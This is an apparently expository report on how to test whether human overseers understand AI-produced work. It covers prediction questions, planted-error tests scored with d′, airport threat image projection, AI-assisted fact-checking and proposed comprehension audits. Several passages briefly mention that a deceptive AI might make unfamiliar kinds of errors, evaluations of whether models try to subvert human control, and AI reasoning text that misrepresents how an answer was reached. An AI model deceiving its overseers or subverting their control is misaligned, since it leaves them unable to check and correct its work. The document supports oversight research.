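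Accurate predictions are good evidence of understanding, but some people make them using a wrong theory. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people a social media feed and asked them to work out how an algorithm had ranked the posts. Participants then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. Those who had worked out the rule exactly were right 97.5% of the time. But 8% of all participants got at least 80% right with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real rule. One participant predicted that the shorter post would rank higher and was right 87% of the time, though the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views.

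These wrong theories worked because they usually led to the same predictions as the right one. In the study's posts, ranking by retweets always agreed with ranking by likes, so a participant's predictions could not show which they had in mind. An examiner therefore needs cases where the correct rule and the likely wrong ones lead to different answers.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a task where background knowledge was no help. People looked at wavy lines, each with a heatmap showing which part a simulated AI had relied on, and predicted whether the AI would put the line in Class A or Class B. The AI's choice depended on whether that part contained a peak or a dip. After 20 practice lines with feedback, people predicted 20 more without it. When the heatmaps were fully accurate, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 right, a score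 that fewer than one in 100 guessers would reach. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule, while nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern.

Some of those 11 people may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words, but an examiner still learns more by asking for a reason as well as a prediction. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were again unreliable. When the heatmaps were 55% accurate, participants' predictions were right 52.5% of the time, little better than a coin toss, yet 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

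An explanation can also raise people's confidence much more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered versions of yes-or-no questions, with and without the model's explanation of its original answer. With the explanation, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a plausible detail in the explanation that was irrelevant to the new question.

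Predicting an AI's behaviour is not quite the same as understanding its work, however. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people an AI's written reasoning about simple maths problems and asked which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if removed. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one example, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The result is a reason not to treat an AI's written reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer. An overseer needs to know which facts the conclusion depends on, rather than which sentences influenced the AI's wording, so the examiner should ask about those facts.

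### Questions that change an assumption

In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants learned how an AI scores credit applicants, then answered questions about two applicants they had not seen. They could not look up the answers in the system. For example, they had to predict whether the score would rise or fall if one feature increased and everything else stayed the same, and identify which single change would bring the score to 50.

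An examiner can ask both kinds of question about the crashed runs. Does the new procedure's error rate rise or fall if more of the crashes count as errors? It rises, and an overseer who doesn't know this has not followed the example. A harder question is how many of the 12 would have to count as errors before the new procedure's advantage disappears. The answer is seven, as before. To find it, an overseer can set the new procedure's error rate with *x* such crashes equal to the old procedure's 8%:

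(10 + *x*)/(200 + *x*) = 0.08.

Multiplying both sides by 200 + *x* gives 10 + *x* = 16 + 0.08*x*, so 0.92*x* = 6 and *x* is about 6.5, which rounds up to seven.

Wrong answers to this question are informative too. An overseer who says "six" has probably subtracted 10 errors from 16 and forgotten that each crash also adds a run, but they understand most of the problem. An overseer who says "more than six, because the number of runs goes up as well" understands it better than one who says "seven" and can't explain why.

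Once the question has appeared in an examination, other overseers can memorise "seven". Changing the numbers helps a little, but someone who has memorised the formula can still answer. Changing the situation so that the familiar answer is wrong works better.

| What the examiner changes | Correct answer | Who is likely to get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The old procedure made 21 errors instead of 16 | The new procedure did better whatever caused the crashes (10.4% at worst, against 10.5%) | Someone who has learned that the crashes reverse the result |
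| Nothing crashed, but the log lists 12 runs twice | The new procedure did better (5% against 8%) | Someone who only checks whether the log has 200 entries |
| Each crash counts as two errors | Four crashes are enough to remove the advantage | Someone who has memorised "seven" |

The examiner can also ask about a different subject that requires the same reasoning. Suppose 82 of a school's 100 pupils passed an exam last year. This year the school entered only 90 of its 100 pupils and 81 passed, so it reports that the pass rate rose from 82% to 90%. An overseer who understands the crashed runs will ask about the ten pupils who didn't sit the exam. They will also see that the pass rate across all 100 pupils would have fallen, to 81%, only if all ten would have failed. The school may well have improved, though by less than it reports. Someone who has only learned to distrust missing data might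 reject the claim outright.

All these questions test what Lin and colleagues call reconstruction, and they still work if the overseer has a calculator.

### What else a good score could reflect

A score depends heavily on which questions the examiner includes. In Hong and Roth's study, even with explanations, people correctly predicted only 40% of the model's answers when the new question overturned an assumption in the original, compared with 84% when it swapped a word such as "all" for "some". The model's answer often stayed the same after a small change, so people could do well by predicting no change.

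Random selection doesn't solve this problem, because it only makes the test representative of the pool the questions come from. Suppose an overseer correctly answers 90% of questions about missing runs but 30% of questions about an AI that tried many comparisons and reported the best. The overseer would score 78% on average if four-fifths of the questions were about missing runs, and 60% if half were. The examiner should decide how much each kind of error matters, set its share of the questions to match, and then choose questions at random within each kind.

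People can also answer correctly because of general ability, without knowing the particular piece of work. A good statistician who had never seen the AI's write-up could answer every question in the table above, given the basic figures. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) raises this problem for a model that predicts bicycle rentals. People may predict well because they already know, for instance, that fewer people cycle in the rain. The study therefore adds separate questions about how the model works and where it performs badly.

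In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found a strong effect of this kind when language models took the test in place of people. The models had to predict how another AI had classified pieces of text. That AI had misclassified half of them, so a model that always gave the true class would score 50%. Yet with only a description of the task and the names of the classes, models scored above 70% on several datasets, which was possible only if they made some of the same mistakes as the other AI. Adding explanations of how the other AI worked made little difference.

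Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" blocked this shortcut but created another. The explanation that scored best revealed only which label stood for which class, not how the AI made its decisions. As with the red ball, this made it possible to answer correctly without understanding the system.

An examiner can measure the effect of general ability by giving the same questions to equally qualified people who have not studied the analysis. If they average 80% and the overseers average 83%, the overseers' score is little evidence that they know the analysis. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the cases that the AI got wrong. The equivalent for overseers is to ask about choices that a competent outsider would not expect, such as leaving crashed runs out of an error rate. Overseers still need general ability, but having it doesn't show that they have looked at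 what they approved.

Coaching is harder to judge. An assistant can write thousands of practice questions about missing data, and an overseer who works through them may learn a great deal about the subject or only learn to recognise the format. One check is to include a few questions of a kind that has never appeared before. An overseer who gets 90% of the familiar kinds right but only half of the new kind has probably learned how to answer familiar questions more than the subject itself.

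### Who can write the questions when only the AI knows the work

If an AI did the work and no person has followed it closely, the examiner may not know what to ask. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) describes software that can help when the work is a computer program. It analyses a student's code and generates questions about specific parts of it. Each student gets different questions, so sharing answers is little help.

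Even simple questions of this kind can reveal gaps in understanding that a working program hides. Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023), in *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, used them with engineering students right after a classic programming exercise. About 90% of the students solved the exercise, but 27% got at least one question about their own solution wrong. One wrong answer could be a slip, but students who struggled with questions about their program's logic also tended to do worse in the course overall. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a study of students using the AI programming assistant GitHub Copilot, also found that success on a task did not reliably show comprehension. It suggests asking students how a program would behave if someone changed or removed part of the code.

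An AI can write questions about almost any work, but the questions may be wrong. *AutoMCQ* (2025), a tool that uses a small OpenAI model to question students about their code, warns them that its questions may be incorrect and lets them ask for a lecturer to check. Its developers therefore limit it to practice. Current models would write better questions, but an examiner who can't follow the work still couldn't tell which ones are wrong.

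Finding the correct answers is a bigger problem than writing the questions. For a question about changed code, the examiner can make the change and run the program, but the answer key may then include the AI's mistake. Suppose the examiner asks what the new procedure's error rate would be if it had caused all 12 crashes, then records that cause in the log and reruns the AI's analysis. The program leaves out crashed runs whatever their cause, so it still reports 5%. The examiner would then reject an overseer's correct answer of 10.4% and give the mark to anyone who repeated the AI's figure.

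Armstrong's test has the same weakness if the answer key comes from the tutor's own conclusions. When the tutor is wrong, a human who has understood it perfectly will pass by giving the same wrong answers. Asking the AI what would reverse its conclusion is also unreliable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports on models trained to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weaker models predict what the trained models would do. They misled stronger models because they included confident, specific claims about what would change the answer, and those claims were often false.

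Chess is a rare case where examiners can reasonably treat an AI's answers as correct. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted new chess ideas from AlphaZero, an AI that taught itself the game and plays better than any human. Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve positions that depended on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions. All four did better after studying the solutions, but the study was small and had no untaught group for comparison, so practice may explain part of the gain.

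The new positions also showed that one earlier correct answer had been misleading. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before any teaching but missed some of the plan behind it. The grandmaster later rejected AlphaZero's move in a new position based on the same idea.

AlphaZero's record against other players shows that its moves are good, but new research has no such record. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that when nobody can look up the correct answer, we can measure whether people get better at the task itself, for example whether a chess player's rating rises. For overseers, that would mean counting bad approvals, which may not be discovered for years.

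The examiner can avoid the problem by inventing cases. Baer and colleagues knew the correct answers because they had created both the data and the rule. An examiner could similarly generate logs of runs, decide what caused each crash, and ask which procedure did better. Invented logs show whether an overseer understands missing data, but not whether the overseer examined the analysis they approved. The examiner can test that by adding a few questions about the real log, such as how many runs the AI started. Even someone who can't follow the rest of the work can check those answers.

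## Testing with planted errors

An examiner who invents a case can also plant a mistake in it to see whether the overseer finds it. In a planted-error test, the examiner mixes flawed pieces of work with sound ones, and the overseer approves or rejects each. This is closer to the overseer's real job than answering questions, because a question tends to reveal where to look. The test needs sound pieces because an overseer could otherwise get full marks by rejecting everything.

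### Hits and false alarms

Rejecting a flawed item is a *hit*, and rejecting a sound one is a *false alarm*. Suppose two reviewers, Anna and Ben, each judge 20 flawed analyses and 20 sound ones.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed analyses rejected (hits) | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Sound analyses rejected (false alarms) | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Correct verdicts | 32 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Discrimination index (d′) | 1.7 | 0.8 |

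Ben catches more of the flawed analyses, but mainly because he rejects most of what he sees. *Signal detection theory* separates how well people can tell two kinds of item apart from how ready they are to raise the alarm. It assumes that a reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about every item and rejects those that pass a threshold. Suspicion varies from item to item along a bell curve, with a higher average for flawed items than for sound ones. The *discrimination index*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

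d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Anna's d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. Ben's is 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76. Someone who rejects sound and flawed work at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is.

Anna could catch 18 of the 20 flawed analyses, as Ben does, by lowering her threshold for rejection. She would then wrongly reject about seven sound ones, half as many as he does.

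At work, most analyses are sound. Suppose Anna and Ben keep the same rates and each review 100 analyses, ten of them bad. Anna approves 74, of which two are bad (2.7%). Ben approves 28, of which one is bad (3.6%), and he holds up 63 good analyses, compared with her 18. Because d′ doesn't measure how harmful each kind of mistake is, an organisation might still prefer Ben if one bad approval could kill someone, but it would do better to ask Anna to be more cautious.

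### How little a short test shows

An overseer who catches six of eight planted errors has a hit rate of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 35% to 97%, so they might miss most errors or hardly any. Catching 60 of 80 would narrow the interval to 64–84%.

Even 40 items are too few to show that Anna is better than Ben at telling errors from correct items. The 95% interval for d′ is roughly 0.8 to 2.6 for her and −0.2 to 1.7 for him. Two reviewers with the same true d′ would get estimates at least as far apart as Anna's and Ben's about one time in six.

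### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have enough data to show how many planted errors a fair test needs. Many use *threat image projection*, in which software adds an X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. If the security officer reports a threat, the software reveals the fake, and the officer checks the bag again without it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years.

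Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fake threats per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that officers missed more than a tenth of them on average. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. They accept 0.7 for a first impression or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the result has consequences for an individual. By the formula they used, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 170 fake threats and 0.9 would take nearly 390. With 20 fake threats, reliability would be 0.32, so about two-thirds of the variation in scores would be noise. Overseers may need fewer items, because they probably differ from one another more than officers who have all passed the same training.

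Officers who spotted more fake threats were also more likely to catch the real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle past them in nearly 1,200 covert tests. Few tests have such direct evidence that scores carry over to real work, but the evidence is not conclusive. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one data set and none in another.

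The airport's system recorded only hits and misses, so an officer who suspected every bag, as Ben might, would get an excellent score. Buser and colleagues note that another version, which shows officers complete images of bags with and without threats, can also measure false alarms.

Overseers also see far fewer items than airport officers. The software at this airport added a fake threat to 2.9% of bags. At that rate, an overseer who reviews 500 analyses a year would see about 15 planted errors a year and take almost seven years to reach 100. An organisation could instead hold separate test sessions with many more flawed items, or pool the results of several overseers, as with retests.

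### Students judging proofs

Checking whether a mathematical proof is valid is closer to an overseer's task than airport screening is, because it means looking for faults in reasoning rather than objects. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates who were learning to write proofs. Each student judged four arguments for the claim that if *n*² is divisible by 3, then so is *n*. Earlier students had written all four, and only one was a valid proof.

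At first, only 15 of the 32 verdicts were right. A student who rejected all four arguments without reading them would have got three-quarters right. No student rejected the valid proof, although three were unsure about it. The students struggled more with the flawed arguments, which they rejected only 10 times out of 24.

The most deceptive argument essentially set *n* = 3*m* and showed that *n*² = 9*m*² = 3(3*m*²), which is a multiple of 3. This correctly proves the converse, that if *n* is divisible by 3, then so is *n*². The same argument works with 4 in place of 3, since *n* = 4*m* gives *n*² = 4(4*m*²), but *n*² can be divisible by 4 when *n* is not, as with *n* = 2. Four students accepted the original argument at first, and only two rejected it. One student said she "liked it" and could "see it better than the rest". Selden and Selden conclude that a feeling of understanding sometimes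 misled the students.

Most students checked the arguments line by line and found small slips, such as one letter standing for two numbers. They rarely asked whether the whole argument proved the intended claim. Yet their descriptions of how they read proofs sounded thorough. Several said they would try an example, but few did so in the interview. An examiner who asks overseers how they review work may likewise hear about thorough checks that they don't perform.

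Only the two students who had proved the theorem themselves earlier in the interview pointed out that the deceptive argument proved the converse. This fits Osano's advice to construct before delegating, but two students are very few. One of them also misread another argument because it resembled her own failed first attempt.

By the end of the interview, 26 of the 32 verdicts were right. The interviewer, who also taught the students' course, never said which arguments were valid, but asked questions such as where a letter in the argument had come from. The students could evidently find more flaws when prompted than on their own. An examiner who wants to know what overseers would notice at work should therefore record each verdict before asking about it. Weber (2008) reports that studies have found that mathematics teachers also can't reliably tell whether an argument is a valid proof.

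### Research that increases confidence in a wrong answer

The students had only the arguments in front of them, but overseers can usually look things up. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 106 British freelancers answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. GPT-4 was right on 36 questions and wrong on 12.

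After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. On average they got 74% of the questions right, or 73% if they had also seen GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. They could have got 75% by accepting every answer. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as confirmation.

Some increase in confidence is reasonable, because an answer is more likely to be right if a thorough search turns up nothing against it. But these people were not experts, and their searches often missed the evidence that mattered. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search would expose one wrong answer in five and never cast doubt on a right one. Finding nothing should then raise confidence only to 79%. Searching had some value, since confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right, but it barely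 increased the number of correct answers.

The experiment also shows why an examiner should not rely on the percentage of correct verdicts. Somebody who approved all 48 answers would score 75% without catching a single error. Recchia and colleagues suspect that something similar lies behind an encouraging result from 2022, in which people who consulted a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more messages with the model were less often right. They may have answered what they knew and accepted the model's word for the rest, which can beat both people and model without anyone seeing through a bad argument. (Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.)

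### Help that supports judgement and help that replaces it

Whether an assistant makes reviewers too trusting depends partly on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied people checking the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it judged only 60.5% correctly, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people.

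Jain and colleagues then gave different groups of people different parts of the AI's output for these difficult sentences. Accuracy improved significantly overall only when people saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could easily be chance.

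People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, reaching 86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help. A verdict with a confidence score had the same drawback. Showing people two opposing cases, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", avoided over-reliance but didn't help them. Opposing arguments worked slightly better in an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues with 192 people. The longer 2025 version of *Confirmation bias* reports that the arguments made people more accurate on questions the AI had got wrong, though not overall.

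These effects changed with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool were much better at checking facts unaided, averaging 82.7%. The evidence no longer significantly improved their accuracy, and the full output, with verdict and confidence, reduced it. An employer who picks an assistant because it helped new overseers may therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

An examiner can test whether an overseer resists a wrong verdict by comparing how many planted flaws she catches alone with how many she catches when an assistant assures her that the work is sound. If Anna catches 80% alone but only 50% with the assurance, she is failing to use some of what she understands.

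### Whether the reviewer found the real flaw

A reviewer can reject flawed work for the wrong reason. An overseer who rejects the crashed-runs analysis because 200 runs seem too few would approve it if the AI ran the procedures 2,000 times and again left out the runs that crashed. A correct rejection therefore doesn't show that the overseer will catch the same mistake next time.

In *FindTheFlaws*, a companion to the work on confirmation bias, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) separately measured the ability to judge whether a solution is sound and the ability to identify its fault. They collected correct and flawed solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, and experts recorded what was wrong with most of the flawed ones. They then gave both tasks to AI models and, for some subjects, to human experts.

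In one programming task, experts judged arguments about whether a program worked. Their verdicts scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their description of the fault matched the recorded one only 60% of the time. Recchia and colleagues also looked at arguments that correctly said whether the program worked but gave faulty reasons. The experts identified the fault in only 26% of these arguments, and the best AI model in 40%, so a correct conclusion seems to make bad reasoning harder to notice.

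The exact percentages call for some caution because an AI model decided whether two descriptions of a fault matched, and experts often disagreed about what the fault was. But the gap between rejecting an argument and explaining its fault is a good reason to ask overseers to do both. Suppose Anna can name the real flaw in 14 of her 16 hits and Ben in nine of his 18. Ben has more hits, but Anna has more hits that she can explain correctly.

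The examiner should also ask for reasons when an overseer rejects a supposedly sound item. The overseer may have found a flaw that the examiner didn't know about, which would count as a false alarm under the answer key.

### How planted errors differ from real ones

A planted error may stand out. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a test of 83 airport officers on 600 X-ray images with fake threats. About one in six images looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to the laptop and belt beside it. Officers found these badly aligned threats easier to spot, but the overall effect was small. The researchers estimate that without the bad alignment, officers at that airport would have missed 12.8% of the fake threats instead of 11.7%.

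If an examiner plants a mistake in a written analysis by changing an error rate in the text but not in the table, an overseer can find the mismatch without understanding either. The examiner therefore has to carry the mistake through every figure that depends on it. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, recommends preparing two versions of each case that differ in exactly one fact, so that nothing else can reveal which one is flawed. If different overseers see the two versions, the examiner can also tell whether they are reacting to the flaw or to something else in the case.

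Real mistakes make even better test material. The wrong answers in the confirmation-bias experiment and all the flawed medical answers in *FindTheFlaws* were GPT-4's own mistakes. An organisation can keep a file of mistakes its AI systems have made and use them in later tests. But the file will contain only mistakes somebody discovered, and the most dangerous ones may be those nobody has noticed. Recchia and colleagues warn that a deceptive AI might also make different kinds of errors from those in their collection.

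People also look harder when they expect to find something, and research on visual search has repeatedly shown that they are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Anna knew that many of the 40 analyses in her test were flawed. Suppose that at work, where few analyses are flawed, her threshold for rejecting one rises by half a standard deviation. Her d′ stays at 1.68, but she catches 63% of flaws instead of 80%, and her false alarms fall from 20% to 9%. This makes d′ a better guide to her performance at work than her hit rate, though d′ will also fall if she stops reading carefully.

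Airports reduce the problem by hiding the tests in ordinary work. Officers know the software is testing them, but not which bags it will use. An organisation could put occasional flawed analyses among the ones an overseer reviews, as long as it withdraws each one before anybody acts on it. Overseers will gradually learn what the planted errors look like, so the examiner has to keep inventing new ones. *Covert Testing*, an archived page from the US Transportation Security Administration, describes the same cycle, in which testers start again with harder methods once officers consistently discover the current ones.

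### When the reviewer's own AI finds the error

An overseer with an AI assistant may pass a planted-error test without finding any of the errors themselves. In *FindTheFlaws*, the best AI model identified the fault in 80% of flawed medical answers, while a single clinician identified it in 34%. Several clinicians working together might have done better, but the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are stronger.

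Overseers who must locate and explain each flaw cannot pass by rejecting every item, and they find it harder to get credit just for noticing that an item looks odd. An AI assistant can supply both the location and the explanation, so the examiner still has to supervise the test.

Assistants still miss some errors, and whether they find one can depend on how the overseer asks. Lavinda gave the free version of ChatGPT five chemistry reports, each with a deliberate alteration. When asked only to evaluate the results, it found three of the five. It found the other two when the user added that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. In one of those two, it recognised that the units were wrong but kept a conclusion that no longer followed. The trial was tiny, but it suggests that overseers should be asked to correct the work as well as explain the flaw. Otherwise, an overseer who copies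 the assistant's explanation might get full marks while leaving the wrong answer in place.

### When experts disagree about the answer

Anyone who marks a planted-error test needs to know which items are flawed. That is easy if the examiner changed a number, but overseers of research also judge whether a project is worth doing and whether its method will work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how far researchers agree on such questions. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 AI-written research proposals. Four researchers judged each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs.

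When two researchers compared the same two proposals before discussing them, they preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, but agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence afterward. For their final test, they kept 92 pairs in which one proposal had scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Even for these relatively clear cases, they estimate that other researchers would agree with the answer key only 77% of the time.

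A pass mark set without allowing for this would fail many experts. If an examiner used 40 such pairs and required 32 correct answers, about 60% of researchers with that level of agreement would fail. The examiner can't get a better answer key from an AI either, because the best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time.

Some of the disagreements had a right answer. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about facts nobody had yet established, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. Another 21% arose because researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently.

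Experts should usually agree more about planted errors than about which of two proposals is better, because finding a mistake in a finished analysis is a more clearly defined task. The examiner can check this by giving each item to several experts who don't know where the error is, and can drop any item they don't agree on. This makes the test fairer, but it leaves out the contested judgements on which a decision to approve research may depend. For those judgements, the examiner can mark whether an overseer has read the proposal correctly and knows the earlier work, without marking which proposal they prefer.

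## Testing by oral examination

In an oral examination, the examiner can ask an overseer what their explanation of a planted error meant, then change the case and ask again, while making sure that nobody consults an AI assistant. A written test allows only one explanation, with no follow-up questions. Bodkin and colleagues designed their comprehension audits as oral examinations. They know of no published scheme for checking the leading AI companies that requires staff to show they understand their own work.

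### How a comprehension audit works

Auditors examine a *contribution*, such as a finished experiment and its conclusions, or a change to how the company trains a model. One contribution may include hundreds of AI agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results answers for all of it, however much of it the AI did. The audit has seven steps:

1. The auditors choose a contribution. They may pick it because it is important or new, because people seem to have stopped reading the work closely, or at random.
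2. They prepare without telling the people responsible. They read the code, logs and records of decisions, and draw up topics and follow-up questions. They may use AI to learn about the work, but must understand it well enough to run the meeting themselves.
3. They give the team short notice. The organisation proposes who will attend, and the auditors can call in anyone else who played a material part. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the contribution goes on hold.
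4. The team answers questions for up to about 90 minutes. Its members may use tools, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work.
5. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. One critical gap in knowledge is enough for a failure.
6. The team can ask for corrections to the draft report and appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the original meeting, so that an appeal doesn't give the team more time to study. Any restrictions stay in force meanwhile.
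7. After a failure, the company pauses every release that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the team has shown the auditors that it has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the releases affected.

No company has tried this yet. Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but they will study whether AI models try to subvert human control, not whether OpenAI's staff understand their work. Bodkin and colleagues propose a trial of 22 audits over three months, in which the auditors would have no power to stop a release. The trial would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (roughly 45 per audit) and 150 hours of staff time (roughly seven per audit).

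### What the team has to know

The audit asks for different depths of understanding on different subjects:

| Depth | Subjects | What the team has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, and the process the team followed | Thorough knowledge, including why the team made its main choices and how the work can fail |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results | Good familiarity, and signs that the team considered them with care |
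| Limited | The inner workings of AI models and the root causes of their behaviour | No more than the field as a whole knows |

For each important aspect, at least one of the people responsible must be able to answer questions about it. If the person who understood something has left, those who build on it get a limited time to learn it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months for important systems.

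Requiring one person to know everything would be unrealistic, but a team can meet this rule without combining its members' knowledge. In the earlier example, the engineer who knew about the crashes and the statistician who knew about missing data would each answer well on their own subject, and the team would pass. The auditor also needs to ask a question that requires both kinds of knowledge, such as whether the cause of the crashes affects which procedure is better.

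The table also puts the analysis of results in the less demanding middle tier. Two invented cases, which Claude drafted and Bodkin and colleagues edited, show the effect. In one, a team fails after saying that its software leaves out test runs that end early. The software actually fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win on measures for which it had no score. In the other, an engineer gets an odd benchmark result, reruns the test and reports only the new result. The engineer can't justify leaving out the first result, but the team passes because Bodkin and colleagues count this as an error of scientific judgement, not a lack of understanding.

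That distinction makes sense for an engineer who knows the options and picks a poor one. It is harder to defend when someone can't explain why a result should be left out, because they don't know what the conclusion depends on. If a contribution is mainly a conclusion, as in the crashed-runs example, the analysis belongs in the top tier.

### An audit of the crashed runs

Suppose an overseer has approved the switch to the new procedure, and an auditor asks what the experiment found. "The new procedure cut the error rate from 8% to 5%," the overseer says, and gives the AI's explanation for the improvement. The auditor asks how many runs the AI started, and the overseer says 200 of each. The auditor opens the log, which lists 212 runs of the new procedure, and asks about the other 12. "Those crashed," the overseer says. "You leave out incomplete runs because they have no result to score."

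So far the overseer has got one number wrong and given a reason that many people would accept. The auditor then asks which procedure would be better if the new one had caused the crashes. The overseer replies, "Still the new one. We'd log the crashes as a stability problem, but the error rate would be 5%." When the auditor asks what the answer would be if a power cut had caused them, the overseer says it would be the same.

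The overseer gives the same verdict even when the fact that should decide it changes, so the overseer is relaying the AI's answer. Someone who understood the analysis might have said, "I checked that before I signed. A power cut stopped all 12. If the procedure had caused seven or more of them, I'd have kept the old one." The auditor can check that answer against the log.

The order of the questions matters, because the auditor gives away the problem by mentioning the 212 runs. A quick thinker who had never considered missing runs could then work out the rest on the spot. They might pass under the proposed marking guide, which requires only that contributors can reason about a weakness once somebody raises it. The auditor should begin with an open question, such as "What would have made you reject this result?", and write down the answer before opening the log.

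### What a sample of audits can show

Bodkin and colleagues mainly want to detect a general loss of understanding, which doesn't require auditing every contribution. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones all pass is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When *f* is 25% and *n* is 17, that chance is about 0.75%, so auditors have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The other figures in the table are also correct. For a 99% chance, auditors would need 44 audits if 10% of contributions would fail, and 90 if 5% would.

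These figures hold only if auditors never make a mistake. If they catch only half of the teams that don't understand their work, the chance that an audit finds a failure drops from 25% to 12.5%. Seventeen audits then find at least one failure about 90% of the time, and it takes 35 to reach 99%.

Auditors can also fail a team that does understand its work. If they wrongly fail 5% of such teams, 17 audits of teams that all understand their work have a 58% chance of producing at least one false failure. If a quarter of the audited teams don't understand their work, the chance falls to 48% because fewer teams can be wrongly failed. Bodkin and colleagues want a single failure to trigger closer scrutiny, but at this error rate, 17 audits would more often than not trigger it for a company whose staff understood everything.

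The number of failures is more informative. The next table assumes that auditors fail half of the teams that don't understand and 5% of those that do.

| Contributions that the team doesn't understand | Expected failures in 17 audits | Share of failures that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | None |
| 5% | 1.2 | 34% |
| 25% | 2.8 | 77% |

Even with a clean record, the true failure rate could be substantial. If auditors who catch every failure pass 17 contributions in a row, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 16%. If they catch half of the failures, the limit is about 32%. Both calculations treat contributions as independent, although one overworked team may be responsible for several that nobody understands.

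### How far examiners agree

Nobody has measured how often comprehension auditors would be wrong, but medical schools have long studied oral examinations. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 studies. Agreement between examiners ranged from 0.47 to 0.82 on scales where 1 is perfect, and training examiners or standardising the examination raised it from 0.49 to 0.82. These figures are only a rough guide, because about half of the studies had small samples and most took place in a single setting.

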